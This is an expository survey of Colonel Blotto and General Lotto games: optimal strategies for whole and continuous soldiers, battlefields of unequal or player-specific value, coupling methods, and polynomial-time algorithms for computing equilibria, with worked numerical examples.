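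When the stronger player averages a whole number m and the weaker player averages less, the odd distribution is the stronger player's only optimal General Lotto strategy. A bid of x by the weaker player earns at most x/m − 1 against it, so the stronger player's margin is at least 1 − B/A, as in the continuous General Lotto game. The stronger player can implement this strategy in the Blotto game if A is divisible by n and both are even or both are odd, so Hart obtained the same lower bound for all these games. With nine soldiers against six on three battlefields, the stronger player can assign 1, 3 and 5 soldiers to the battlefields in random order and guarantee an expected margin of at least 1/3.

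Hart also gave an upper bound on the stronger player's margin for some games in which n does not divide A. The bound applies when B is even and a multiple of n, and B/n is less than ⌊A/n⌋. The weaker player can then implement the even distribution, which limits the margin to (A − B)/(B + n). With ten soldiers against six on three battlefields, for example, the weaker player can assign 0, 2 and 4 soldiers to the battlefields at random and hold the margin to 4/9.

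Exact formulas for a wide range of these unequal games came only in 2025.

### The range of optimal strategies

In the continuous game with equal budgets and at least three equal battlefields, every optimal strategy has the same marginals. With whole soldiers, the marginals can differ between optimal strategies, because a player may favour even bids, odd bids or neither.

A strategy's spectrum is the fraction of battlefields that receive each number of soldiers. In 2017 Dziubiński constructed further optimal strategies for equal armies and used them to describe every spectrum an optimal strategy can have when n divides the army size.

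In some games, parity limits which mixtures of the odd and even distributions a player can implement. With six soldiers on three battlefields, every allocation contains either no odd bids or two, so at most two thirds of a player's bids can be odd. A player can reach this limit by choosing (3, 3, 0), (4, 1, 1) or (3, 2, 1) with equal probability and assigning the three numbers to the battlefields at random. The bids 1 and 3 then each have probability 1/3, and 0, 2 and 4 each have probability 1/9. This strategy is optimal because it produces a mixture of the odd and even distributions, even though no strategy produces the odd distribution alone in this game.

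A player can also bid 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. One strategy of this kind, which Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski give, uses these divisions in random order:

| Division | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1/10 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 3/10 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 3/10 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 3/10 |

Dziubiński showed in 2017 that bids can be uniform on the whole numbers from 0 to 2m for every odd n that divides the number of soldiers. For even n, the player can again pair the battlefields and split 2m soldiers across each pair in all possible ways.

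Of the seven ways to divide six soldiers into three groups, all but (6, 0, 0) and (5, 1, 0) appear in some optimal strategy. The division (5, 1, 0) breaks even against 0, 2 and 4 in random order, but loses on average to an opponent who bids each number from 0 to 4 equally often, because raising a bid from 4 to 5 gains less than adding that soldier to another group. An optimal strategy must at least break even on average against every opposing strategy, so it cannot include this division.

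In 1949 John Tukey asked which allocations are "good", meaning that some equilibrium uses them. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, relying partly on Dziubiński's work, answer this for equal armies when the number of battlefields n is even and divides the number of soldiers in each army. An allocation is then good exactly when no battlefield receives more than 2m soldiers, where m is the average per battlefield.

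Their proof starts from the strategy that divides 2m soldiers over each pair independently, and swaps bids between two of its allocations. With eight soldiers on four battlefields, for example, each pair gets four soldiers. The strategy never uses (1, 1, 4, 2), whose pairs add up to 2 and 6, but it uses (1, 3, 4, 0) and (3, 1, 2, 2) with equal probability. Replacing these two with (1, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 3, 2, 0) leaves the frequency of every bid on every battlefield unchanged, so the new strategy, which uses (1, 1, 4, 2), is also optimal.

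This leaves experimenters with many possible predictions to test against real players. If each side divides 120 soldiers among six battlefields, for example, every allocation with at most 40 soldiers on each battlefield belongs to some optimal strategy.

### When ties are worth more or less

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein used these same numbers in an experiment published in 2012, but counted a tied battlefield as a loss for both players. The game is no longer constant-sum under this rule, so different equilibria can have different payoffs. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski show that players can still use the uniform distribution on 0 to 40 in equilibrium. Every bid in that range ties with the same probability, 1/41, so the new tie rule doesn't favor any of them. Each player wins 120/41 battlefields on average, or about 2.93.

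Players can avoid ties if one uses only even numbers and the other only odd numbers. This is also an equilibrium of the experimental game, and each player wins three battlefields on average. But two players who both use only even numbers are no longer in equilibrium, because either can avoid ties by switching to odd numbers. If a tie were instead worth slightly more than half a battlefield to each player, pairing even with odd would not be an equilibrium, because both players would want more ties. When n is even and divides the army, strategies with uniform bids from 0 to 2m are the only ones that remain equilibrium strategies whether a tie is worth slightly more or slightly less than half.

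To get a more specific prediction, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated players learning from each other's past choices over 50 million rounds of fictitious play. They used the Colonel Lotto version of the experimental game to keep the number of strategies manageable. The resulting mixed strategy used 11,008 divisions of the army. Its most frequent choice was 20 soldiers on every battlefield, also the most common in the experiment. The human players' fourth most common choice, sending all 120 soldiers to one battlefield, was not part of the simulated strategy.

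## 2014 to 2024: battlefields of unequal value

Roberson's formulas cover three or more battlefields only if all the battlefields have the same value. Real targets and electoral districts usually differ in value, and these differences cause two difficulties for the weaker player.

In the Lotto equilibrium, the weaker player's bid on a large battlefield can exceed that player's whole budget, because bids on battlefield i range up to 2v_i. With values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a budget of b = 0.9, the bid on the first battlefield is 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise uniform on [0, 1]. It exceeds 0.9 on 9% of draws, so no coupling of the bids across battlefields can always keep their total within the budget.

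The other difficulty arises even when no bid exceeds the budget. Suppose five battlefields are worth 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and b is 0.6. No Lotto bid then exceeds 0.5. If the battlefields had equal values, the weaker player could contest any three of them, because every set of three would use the same amount on average. With unequal values, contesting a set of battlefields uses, on average, an amount equal to their total value, and that amount has to match the budget of 0.6. Only battlefields 1, 2 and 5 together are worth exactly 0.6, and a player who always chose them would never contest the other two.

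### Equal budgets

With equal budgets, both players contest every battlefield, so each needs only bids that are uniform on [0, 2v_i] and add up to 1. Kovenock and Roberson describe a method that Oliver Gross used in 1950 and Jean-François Laslier in 2002. The player merges the battlefields into three groups, draws a triangle whose side lengths are the groups' total values, and divides the budget among the groups with Gross and Wagner's hemisphere. Each group's bid is then uniform between 0 and twice the group's value. The player splits that bid among the group's battlefields in proportion to their values, which makes the bid on each battlefield uniform on [0, 2v_i].

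The five battlefields above could form groups worth 0.45 (0.25 and 0.2), 0.35 (0.25 and 0.1) and 0.2. If the first group receives 0.54, its two battlefields get 0.30 and 0.24.

The triangle method works only if every group is worth less than half the total. It fails for four equal battlefields, because merging any two creates a group worth exactly half, but Gross and Wagner's polygon already covers that game. If a single battlefield is worth half or more, the player again sends everything there. Together, these methods cover all games with equal budgets and common values.

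Caroline Thomas's *N-dimensional Blotto game with heterogeneous battlefield values* (2018) also assumes equal budgets and common values, with at least three battlefields. Thomas uses an irregular polygon with one side for each battlefield, so the player doesn't have to merge battlefields. The construction gives new optimal strategies for games that already had a solution.

### Several battlefields of each value

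In 2014, Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry solved some games in which the players have different budgets and the battlefields have different values (*The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*). Their solution sorts the battlefields into groups of equal value. Each player divides the budget among the groups in proportion to their total values, then uses Roberson's strategy within each group. The division among groups is the same on every draw, but an opponent who knows it gains nothing.

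Schwartz and colleagues require b to be greater than 2/n_j for every group j, where n_j is the number of battlefields in the group. Since b is at most 1, every value must occur on at least three battlefields. Under this condition, they prove that the Lotto marginals are the only equilibrium marginals and that the weaker player's share is b/2.

For example, suppose three battlefields are worth 1/5 each and three are worth 2/15 each, and b is 0.8. The stronger player sends 0.6 to the more valuable group and 0.4 to the other, while the weaker player sends 0.48 and 0.32. Each group then becomes a game with three equal battlefields and a budget ratio of 0.8, which Roberson had solved.

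The method fails at b = 0.5. The weaker player would send 0.3 to the more valuable group, but the Lotto marginals include bids of up to 0.4 on a battlefield in that group. The player's whole budget of 0.5 would cover such a bid, so the method fails because it gives each group a fixed amount.

A game fails Schwartz and colleagues' condition if even one battlefield has a value that no other battlefield shares. They consider the cases outside their condition to be of limited practical interest, which seems too optimistic.

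Kovenock and Roberson say they had already circulated a more general version of this construction. In their paper, released as a working paper in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021, the two players can also value the same battlefield differently.

### When the players disagree about values

A game with player-specific values is not constant-sum, because the loser of a battlefield may value it more than the winner does. Kovenock and Roberson found all the equilibria of the General Lotto game with such values.

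Let v_i be the value of battlefield i to the stronger player and w_i its value to the weaker, with each player's values adding up to 1. Let μ and λ be the marginal values of budget to the stronger and the weaker player. Each battlefield again works like an all-pay auction, with a prize worth v_i/μ to the stronger player and w_i/λ to the weaker. Let H_i be the larger of these two amounts and L_i the smaller.

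- The player with the larger prize bids uniformly on [0, L_i], and spends L_i/2 on average.
- The player with the smaller prize bids 0 with probability 1 − L_i/H_i and otherwise uniformly on [0, L_i], and spends L_i²/(2H_i) on average.

Each player's expected total allocation across all battlefields must equal that player's budget. This gives two equations for the two Lagrange multipliers on the budgets, and every solution yields an equilibrium.

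With common values, the ratio between the two players' prizes is the same on every battlefield. One player therefore has the larger prize everywhere, and the equations have only one solution. With player-specific values, the stronger player may have the larger prize on some battlefields and the weaker player on others, and a change in prices can change which player has the larger prize on a given battlefield. The equations can then have several solutions.

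Kovenock and Roberson give an example with equal budgets of 1. Call the players Red and Blue. One group of battlefields, Red's favourites, is worth 0.81 to Red and 0.09 to Blue. Blue's favourites are worth 0.81 to Blue and 0.09 to Red, and a neutral group is worth 0.10 to both. There are five equilibria, with each player's share measured by that player's own values:

| Red's share | Blue's share | Red's spending on Blue's favourites | Blue's spending on Blue's favourites |
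|---|---|---|---|
| 0.926 | 0.538 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.865 | 0.762 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.762 | 0.865 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 0.538 | 0.926 | 0.003 | 0.16 |

In the equilibrium that is best for Red, Red spends two thirds of its budget on battlefields worth only 0.09 to Red. Blue has to spend nearly its whole budget defending them, so Red wins almost all the other battlefields with little of its own budget and has no better use for the rest. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players spend half their budgets on the neutral group and mostly leave each other's favourites alone.

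Common values rule out such differences in payoffs, because the game is then constant-sum and has a single value. Without common values, if Red and Blue choose strategies from different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium. Kovenock and Roberson also show that the example still has several equilibria with different payoffs after any small enough change to the budgets and values.

To carry a Lotto equilibrium over to the Blotto game, they group the battlefields that have the same pair of values and fix each group's budget, as Schwartz and colleagues do. They require L_j/H_j to be at least 2/n_j in every group, which means that the player with the smaller prize must contest at least two of the group's battlefields on average. With common values, L_j/H_j equals b, so this is the condition of Schwartz and colleagues with the boundary case included.

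### Which Lotto marginals fit a hard budget

Vianney Perchet, Philippe Rigollet and Thibaut Le Gouic removed the need for groups of identical battlefields in *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings*, which they posted in 2022 and published in 2024. They used joint mixability, a concept from probability theory. Random variables are jointly mixable if some coupling gives them the same total on every draw. Three fair coin tosses that each count as 0 or 1 are not jointly mixable, because their total would always have to be 1.5, and whole numbers cannot add up to that.

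A player's Lotto bids use the whole budget on average, so they fit a hard budget exactly when they are jointly mixable. Suppose the bid on battlefield i is 0 with probability 1 − p_i and otherwise uniform on [0, ℓ_i]. Perchet and colleagues prove that such bids are jointly mixable if and only if

max ℓ_i ≤ ½ × (p_1ℓ_1 + … + p_nℓ_n).

The right-hand side is the player's average total spending, so the condition means that no bid may range above the budget.

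The condition is necessary because no single bid can exceed the total. The proof that it is also sufficient uses a theorem that Bin Wang and Ruodu Wang published in 2016 about variables whose densities never increase. A lump of probability at 0 has no density, so Perchet and colleagues first spread it evenly over a short interval above 0. They then shrink the interval's length to 0 and show that a valid coupling still exists in the limit.

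With common values, ℓ_i is 2v_i for both players, so the smaller budget decides. Both players can couple their Lotto marginals exactly when

max v_i ≤ b/2.

Values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 meet this condition only if b is 1. With equal budgets, the player couples the bids by drawing the bid for the battlefield worth 0.5 uniformly from [0, 1] and splitting the rest of the budget between the other two in the ratio 3 to 2.

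The five battlefields worth 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 pass for every b ≥ 0.5, although they never satisfy the condition of Schwartz and colleagues. At b = 0.5, the weaker player can toss a coin. On heads, they draw Z uniformly from [0, 0.5] and bid Z and 0.5 − Z on the first two battlefields. On tails, they divide 0.5 among the other three using Gross and Wagner's triangle with sides of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The bids on each battlefield then have the right marginal distribution and always total 0.5. The stronger player's expected share of the value is 0.75, and the weaker player's is 0.25.

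Games that fail the condition need different marginals, and Bichler and Ghosh gave an efficient approximation for them in November 2026.

The theorem also covers player-specific values, where a Lotto equilibrium carries over to the Blotto game exactly when no L_i exceeds the smaller budget. Kovenock and Roberson had shown that this condition is necessary, and its sufficiency follows from joint mixability. It can be much easier to meet than their group condition. If Red and Blue have nine favourites each and there are two neutral battlefields, with equal values within each group, no bid in any of the five equilibria exceeds 0.5, so all five are equilibria of the Blotto game with these 20 battlefields. Under the group condition, the two most lopsided equilibria would need at least 113 battlefields in each group of favourites.

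### From n bids to four

The theorem guarantees that a coupling exists but does not provide a way to sample from it, so Perchet and colleagues compute one approximately. They reduce the problem to at most four random variables, because working with all the bids at once would take too long. Ten bids on a grid of 100 steps, for example, have 100^10 combinations.

The first step breaks the strategy into simpler plans. Under each plan, the player contests some battlefields for certain, ignores others, and leaves at most one undecided. The plans must all cost the whole budget on average, and together they must contest each battlefield with the right probability. For the five battlefields with b = 0.6, the weaker player can use these plans:

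| Probability of the plan | Contested for certain | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1, 2 and 5 | none |
| 0.4 | 3 and 4 | 1 or 2, chosen by a coin toss; contested with probability 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 3, 4 and 5 | 1 or 2, chosen by a coin toss; contested with probability 0.4 |

The player contests every battlefield with probability 0.6 overall. For battlefield 1, the first row contributes 0.4, the second 0.4 × ½ × 0.8 = 0.16 and the third 0.2 × ½ × 0.4 = 0.04. Each outcome of the coin toss counts as a separate plan, which makes five plans in total. n plans are always enough.

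The player can't choose the bid on the undecided battlefield independently of the other bids. In the second row, the bids on battlefields 3 and 4 add up to only 0.4 on average, so the player can leave the undecided battlefield empty only on draws where those two bids add up to 0.6.

In the second step, while more than three bids are uniform, the player merges the two with the shortest ranges into one uniform bid whose range is as long as both together. After drawing the merged bid, the player splits it in proportion to the original ranges, as in the method of Gross and Laslier. The stronger player's five bids have ranges of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Merging 0.2 with 0.4 gives 0.6, and merging the other 0.4 with a 0.5 gives 0.9. This leaves ranges of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

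Merging never violates the condition for joint mixability. If there are at least four uniform bids, the two shortest ranges make up at most half of the combined length, and half of that length is at most the budget. The procedure ends with at most three uniform bids and the undecided bid.

When all the remaining bids are uniform, as they always are for the stronger player under common values, a construction based on a triangle gives an exact solution. The weaker player's problem is harder because of the undecided bid, and Perchet and colleagues solve it numerically. They round the bids to a grid and build a table with a probability for every combination of three bids and a small rounding term. The fourth bid is whatever remains of the budget.

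The algorithm starts with all entries in the table equal. It finds the bid whose distribution is furthest from its target, rescales the entries to correct that distribution, and repeats until all four distributions are close enough. This is a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard tool for finding joint distributions with given marginals. A final adjustment keeps every draw exactly on budget, so the only errors are in the marginals.

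With common values, the number of arithmetic operations needed to produce a strategy within ε of optimal is at most proportional to

n² + log(1/ε)/ε⁴.

The bound does not depend on the budgets or on how the value is spread, as long as max v_i ≤ b/2. High accuracy takes a lot of computation, because halving ε multiplies the second term by more than 16. For ε = 0.01, the grid divides the stronger player's budget into 800 steps, and the table can have hundreds of millions of entries. With player-specific values, m/ε replaces 1/ε, where m is the largest ratio between the two players' values for the same battlefield. Bichler and Ghosh later replaced the table with exact couplings that take time proportional to n per draw.

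### Many battlefields and head starts

With enough battlefields, players can reach an approximate equilibrium without an exact coupling. In *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019), each player draws the Lotto bids independently, then multiplies them all by the same factor so that they add up to the budget. If every draw is 0, the player bids nothing.

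Rescaling changes the marginals, but only slightly when n is large, because high and low bids tend to cancel out. With equal budgets and equal battlefields, the standard deviation of the total before rescaling is about 0.58/√n of the budget, or a third for three battlefields and 6% for 100.

Vu and colleagues prove that in a game with n battlefields, neither player can gain more than a fraction ε of the total value by deviating, where ε shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The players may value the same battlefield differently, but the proof assumes that the values, before they are scaled to add up to 1, stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows. This prevents a few battlefields from dominating the game. For a given n, ε is larger when the budgets or the values are more unequal.

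Under the same assumption, a game with common values and a fixed b satisfies max v_i ≤ b/2 once n is large enough, so an exact coupling exists there too. Rescaling is simpler, since a draw takes only about n operations. But more computing time cannot improve its accuracy for a given game, whereas the method of Perchet and colleagues can reach any ε.

Vu and colleagues also apply the strategy to contests in which a higher bid raises the chance of winning a battlefield but does not guarantee it. The error in these contests also depends on how closely the rule for winning a battlefield resembles the one in Colonel Blotto.

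Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, add head starts and differences in effectiveness. If the players bid x and y on battlefield i, the first player wins it when

x > q_i × y − p_i.

Here p_i is the first player's head start on battlefield i, which is negative if the opponent has the advantage, and each unit the opponent bids there counts as much as q_i units from the first player. If p_i = 0.1 and q_i = 2, for example, the first player must bid more than 0.3 to beat a bid of 0.2.

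Head starts make the prices harder to find. Without them, one can first solve for the ratio of the two prices and then calculate the prices. A head start is a fixed amount of budget, so the levels of the prices matter as well as their ratio, and one has to find both prices at once. The usual theorems do not guarantee that a solution exists. Vu and Loiseau use topology to prove that one does, and they give an efficient algorithm that approximates the marginals as closely as desired. A direct exact calculation would take time exponential in the number of battlefields.

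These marginals give an equilibrium of the General Lotto game for all head starts and levels of effectiveness. For hard budgets, Vu and Loiseau find exact equilibria only in several special cases. In other cases they use rescaling, which again has a small error only when there are many battlefields.

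## 2016 to 2023: polynomial-time algorithms for whole soldiers

The discrete Blotto game has finitely many allocations, so a player can in principle solve it with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The variables are the probability of each of the player's allocations and U, the expected share the player can guarantee. For each of the opponent's possible allocations, a constraint requires the player's expected share against it to be at least U. Standard methods find the largest possible U in time polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. But with 100 soldiers on each side and ten battlefields, the program has about 4.3 trillion variables and about as many constraints.

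Between 2016 and 2022, computer scientists found three ways to avoid listing the allocations. All three work for unequal armies and for battlefields of unequal value, where Hart's formulas rarely apply.

### Tables of marginals and the ellipsoid method

*From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) replaces a mixed strategy with a table of its marginals, the probabilities that the player sends a given number of soldiers to a given battlefield. For 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, the table has 1,010 entries. The expected share against any fixed allocation is a linear function of these entries, so the problem is still a linear program, but now with about a thousand variables.

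There are still far too many constraints to list. Each of the opponent's allocations adds one, and others are needed to exclude tables that meet the budget on average but have no joint distribution that meets it on every draw.

The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program without a list of its constraints. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is known to contain a solution, and tests the point at its centre. If the centre breaks a constraint, the method uses that constraint to decide which half of the ellipsoid to discard, then encloses the other half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. It needs only a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that the point meets every constraint or returns a constraint that the point breaks.

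For the payoff constraints, the oracle only has to find the opponent's best reply to the proposed table. Let c_i(s) be the value that the opponent wins on average by sending s soldiers to battlefield i, and let d(i, t) be the most that t soldiers can win on the first i battlefields. Then

d(i, t) = the largest value of d(i − 1, t − s) + c_i(s), for s from 0 to t.

This is dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. With 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, it takes about 50,000 additions to find the best of 4.3 trillion replies. The whole algorithm then works like this:

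1. The ellipsoid method proposes a table of marginals and a guaranteed share U.
2. Dynamic programming finds the opponent's best reply. If the player's share against it is below U, the proposal breaks the constraint for that reply.
3. A second test checks whether some mixed strategy produces the table. A theorem by Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver turns any procedure that maximises linear functions over a set into a separation oracle for that set. Here the same dynamic program does the maximising.
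4. When the method has found the best table, another result by the same three mathematicians breaks it down into a mixture of actual allocations. In the example, 1,011 allocations are always enough.

The result is an exact equilibrium strategy that uses about a thousand of the trillions of possible allocations. News reports in 2016 announced that a 95-year-old problem had been solved. For whole soldiers, this was true in the sense that the algorithm can find an equilibrium of any given game, but it doesn't give a general formula for the equilibrium.

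The algorithm was also far too slow to use. Later papers give different running times for armies of A soldiers on n battlefields, about A^12 × n^4 operations in one and A^13 × n^14 in another. For 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, even the smaller figure is 10^28 operations.

The method allows any payoff rule on each battlefield, as long as one player's gain is the other's loss and the results on different battlefields add up. A game with just two battlefields can therefore represent any finite two-player zero-sum game. If the payoffs need not sum to a constant, two battlefields can represent any finite two-player game, and computing an equilibrium becomes PPAD-hard. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) examines this hardness in detail.

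The algorithm also requires interchangeable soldiers. In *Computational Analyses of the Electoral College*, Dehghani, Saleh and colleagues let each unit have a different strength on each battlefield, as submarines and tanks do. They prove that finding a best reply is then NP-hard, even when the opponent's allocation is fixed and known. Since the 2016 method needs a best reply at every step, it no longer runs in polynomial time. They take this as strong evidence that optimal strategies are hard to find in such games.

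### Allocations as paths, strategies as flows

Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016) found a linear program small enough to write out in full. They added variables, because a set that needs a huge number of constraints in one space may need far fewer in a space with more dimensions. Their paper, *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, has a journal version called *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games*.

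The extra variables come from a layered graph, with one layer for the start and one for the position after each battlefield. Each point in a layer represents the number of soldiers the player has placed so far, so every path begins at 0. An edge from 3 to 5 between two later layers means sending two soldiers to the next battlefield. The paths from 0 to the full army correspond one-to-one with the possible allocations.

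A mixed strategy is then a flow of size 1 through the graph. An allocation with probability 0.3 sends 0.3 along its path, and the flow on an edge is the total probability of the allocations that use it. Numbers on the edges form a valid flow if none is negative, 1 unit leaves the start, and at every point in between as much flows out as flows in.

In a small example, the stronger player has two soldiers, the weaker player has one, and the three battlefields are worth 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The stronger player can choose (2, 0, 0) with probability 1/2, and (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) with probability 1/4 each. The table shows the resulting flow and the weaker player's expected winnings on each battlefield.

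| Battlefield | Flow on each edge | Weaker player wins with no soldier | Weaker player wins with one soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0→1: 1/2, 0→2: 1/2 | 0 | 4/32 |
| 2 | 1→1: 1/4, 1→2: 1/4, 2→2: 1/2 | 3/32 | 7/32 |
| 3 | 1→2: 1/4, 2→2: 3/4 | 3/32 | 7/32 |

On battlefield 2, for instance, the flow on 1→2 is the probability that the stronger player sends a soldier there, and the other two edges mean sending none. The weaker player has three paths, one for each place to send their only soldier. These give the weaker player (4 + 3 + 3)/32, (0 + 7 + 3)/32 and (0 + 3 + 7)/32. All three equal 5/16, so the stronger player is sure of 11/16.

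The weaker player can keep the stronger player from getting more than this share by sending the soldier to battlefield 1 with probability 1/2 and to each of the others with probability 1/4, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The linear program finds such a flow by treating the weaker player's best reply as a heaviest path through that player's layered graph. It adds a variable for each point in the graph. For each edge, it requires the variable at the end to be at least the variable at the start plus the expected winnings on that edge. The variable at the last point is then at least the weaker player's best payoff, and the program minimizes it. The edge constraints replace the dynamic program, so the linear program needs no separation oracle.

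To convert the flow back into a mixed strategy, the player repeatedly picks a path that still carries flow, finds the smallest flow on any of its edges, and subtracts that amount from every edge on the path. Each round empties at least one edge, so the strategy never uses more allocations than there are edges. Different mixed strategies can have the same flow. With six soldiers on four battlefields, an equal mixture of (0, 3, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 1, 2) has the same flow as an equal mixture of (0, 3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0, 3), because all four allocations place three soldiers on the first two battlefields.

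The graph doesn't help in the small game, where it has 12 usable edges but only six paths. But with 100 soldiers and ten battlefields, about 41,000 edges replace 4.3 trillion allocations. In general, the program has on the order of A² × n variables and as many constraints, where A is the size of the larger army and n is the number of battlefields.

Behnezhad and colleagues also give a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any linear program that describes all of a player's optimal strategies needs on the order of A² × n constraints. The proof counts the edges that send more than half the army to one battlefield. No allocation can use two of these edges, so one constraint cannot cover two of them. The worst case is a game where every payoff is zero, so every strategy is optimal. The bound does not rule out faster methods that find just one good strategy or don't use a linear program.

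Behnezhad and colleagues solved their linear program with the simplex method on a dual-core computer. A game with 20 soldiers on each side and ten battlefields took under four seconds. A game with 30 soldiers on each side and 20 battlefields, where each player has about 19 trillion allocations, took just over nine minutes. For equal battlefields, the payoffs were close to those in Roberson's continuous solution, especially when there were many soldiers per battlefield.

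The reverse, solving the continuous game on a fine grid, can go wrong because of ties, as Bichler and Ghosh showed for two battlefields.

### Learning by repeated play

In *Sampling Equilibria*, Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) accepted approximate solutions in order to handle very large armies. They simulated two players who play the game repeatedly and learn from the results using the multiplicative weights method, which the paper calls randomized weighted majority.

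Each player gives every allocation a weight, initially 1, and draws allocations with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, the player calculates the share, from 0 to 1, that every allocation would have earned against the opponent's play. The player then multiplies each allocation's weight by c^x, where x is that allocation's share and c is a constant greater than 1. If c is only slightly above 1, successful allocations become more likely gradually.

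A player's regret is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single allocation in every round. With N possible allocations and T rounds, this method keeps the average regret per round to roughly √(log N / T), whatever the opponent does.

Low regret leads to an equilibrium because the game is constant-sum. Suppose each player afterwards mixes by picking one of their own past allocations at random. A player's best reply to the other's mixed strategy earns at most their average share during the rounds plus their average regret. The average shares add up to 1, so the two best replies together earn at most 1 plus the sum of the average regrets. By the test for an ε-Nash equilibrium, the two mixed strategies form one once that sum is at most ε.

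The number of rounds required is proportional to log N / ε². This is manageable even for huge games, since the natural logarithm of 4.3 trillion is only about 29. But a player seems to need a separate weight for each of the 4.3 trillion allocations.

Beaglehole and colleagues avoid storing the weights by sampling the allocation one battlefield at a time. An allocation's total earnings are a sum over battlefields, so its weight is a product with one factor per battlefield. To choose the first bid, the player needs only the total weight of all the ways to complete the allocation after each possible bid. Dynamic programming computes these totals, using sums where the best-reply calculation uses maximums.

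With two soldiers and three battlefields, for instance, all six allocations start with weight 1. A bid of 0 on the first battlefield leaves three ways to place the remaining soldiers, a bid of 1 leaves two, and a bid of 2 leaves one. The player therefore bids 0, 1 or 2 there with probabilities 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. If later rounds double the factor for a bid of 2 on that battlefield, the probabilities become 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The player then draws the second bid in the same way and sends any remaining soldiers to the third battlefield.

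This already avoids listing the allocations, but the tables of totals still have an entry for every number of soldiers. To shrink them, Beaglehole and colleagues use the fact that a battlefield's factor changes only at numbers of soldiers the opponent has sent there. Between those numbers, an extra soldier would have made no difference, so the factor is a step function whose number of steps depends on the number of rounds, not the size of the army. The totals never fall as the number of soldiers rises, so a step function with few steps can approximate them too. The algorithm finds the end of each step by binary search, which takes about log A tests.

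If the largest possible payoff is fixed, the running time grows roughly as

n^4 × (log A)^4 / ε^6.

Going from a thousand soldiers to a million doubles log A and multiplies this bound by 16, whereas the layered-graph program becomes a million times larger. But halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 64. When A is at most on the order of n², a version with ordinary tables is faster, taking time roughly proportional to A × n² / ε².

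The same method works with more than two players or payoffs that don't sum to a constant, but it then finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a coordinator draws everyone's allocations together, and no player gains by committing to a different allocation before the draw.

### What "polynomial" means here

All three algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of battlefields, but they differ in what they return and in how their running time depends on the size of the armies.

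| Algorithm | Result | Running time in terms of army size |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadinejad and colleagues | exact equilibrium | polynomial in the number of soldiers |
| Behnezhad and colleagues | exact equilibrium | polynomial in the number of soldiers, with a much smaller exponent |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | ε-Nash equilibrium, with high probability | polynomial in the number of digits |

Ahmadinejad and colleagues give each battlefield its own payoff table, with an entry for every pair of bids, so the size of the input is proportional to n × A × B, and it is natural to measure running time by the number of soldiers. In ordinary Blotto, a short rule replaces these tables, and the input contains only the battlefield values and the two army sizes. Both exact algorithms take exponential time in the size of that shorter input.

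The linear program in the layered-graph method can be solved in polynomial time. Beaglehole and colleagues describe the method as potentially exponential even in the number of soldiers, but that description applies to solving the program with the simplex method, which can be very slow on some linear programs.

A computer can therefore find an exact equilibrium of any particular game with moderate armies. But a linear program returns only one equilibrium of one game, and solving 30 soldiers against 25 gives no formula for 31 against 25. This leaves open general questions about the discrete game, such as how the value depends on A and B, which marginals are possible in equilibrium, and what all the optimal strategies have in common.

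### Winning a majority

In some contests, a player cares only about winning more than half the total value. A US presidential candidate, for example, needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes and gains nothing from more. Ahmadinejad and colleagues introduce Blotto as a contest for a majority, but the payoff in their algorithm is the total value won.

Maximizing expected electoral votes can conflict with maximizing the probability of winning the election. In *From Battlefields to Elections*, Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues compare two strategies that both win 280 electoral votes on average. One wins 270 or 290 votes with equal probability, so it always wins the election. The other wins 460 votes with probability 1/10, but otherwise wins only 260 and loses the election.

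The algorithms above fail for this goal because the chance of a majority depends on more than the marginals. Suppose each side has eight soldiers on five equal battlefields, and the opponent plays (1, 1, 1, 1, 4). A player who tosses a coin between (0, 4, 0, 4, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0) wins either two battlefields or four, and so gets a majority half the time. A player who tosses a coin between (0, 4, 2, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 4, 0) always wins three, and so always gets a majority. Yet both strategies have the same marginals, the same flow through the layered graph and the same average of three battlefields.

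Behnezhad and colleagues look for a strategy that wins battlefields worth at least u with probability at least p, whatever the opponent does. Using an example in which the opponent has a much larger army, they prove that maximising expected value can do arbitrarily badly by this standard. One could instead keep the ordinary definition of an equilibrium and set the payoff to 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise, but that payoff is not a sum over battlefields, so neither the table of marginals nor the flow determines it.

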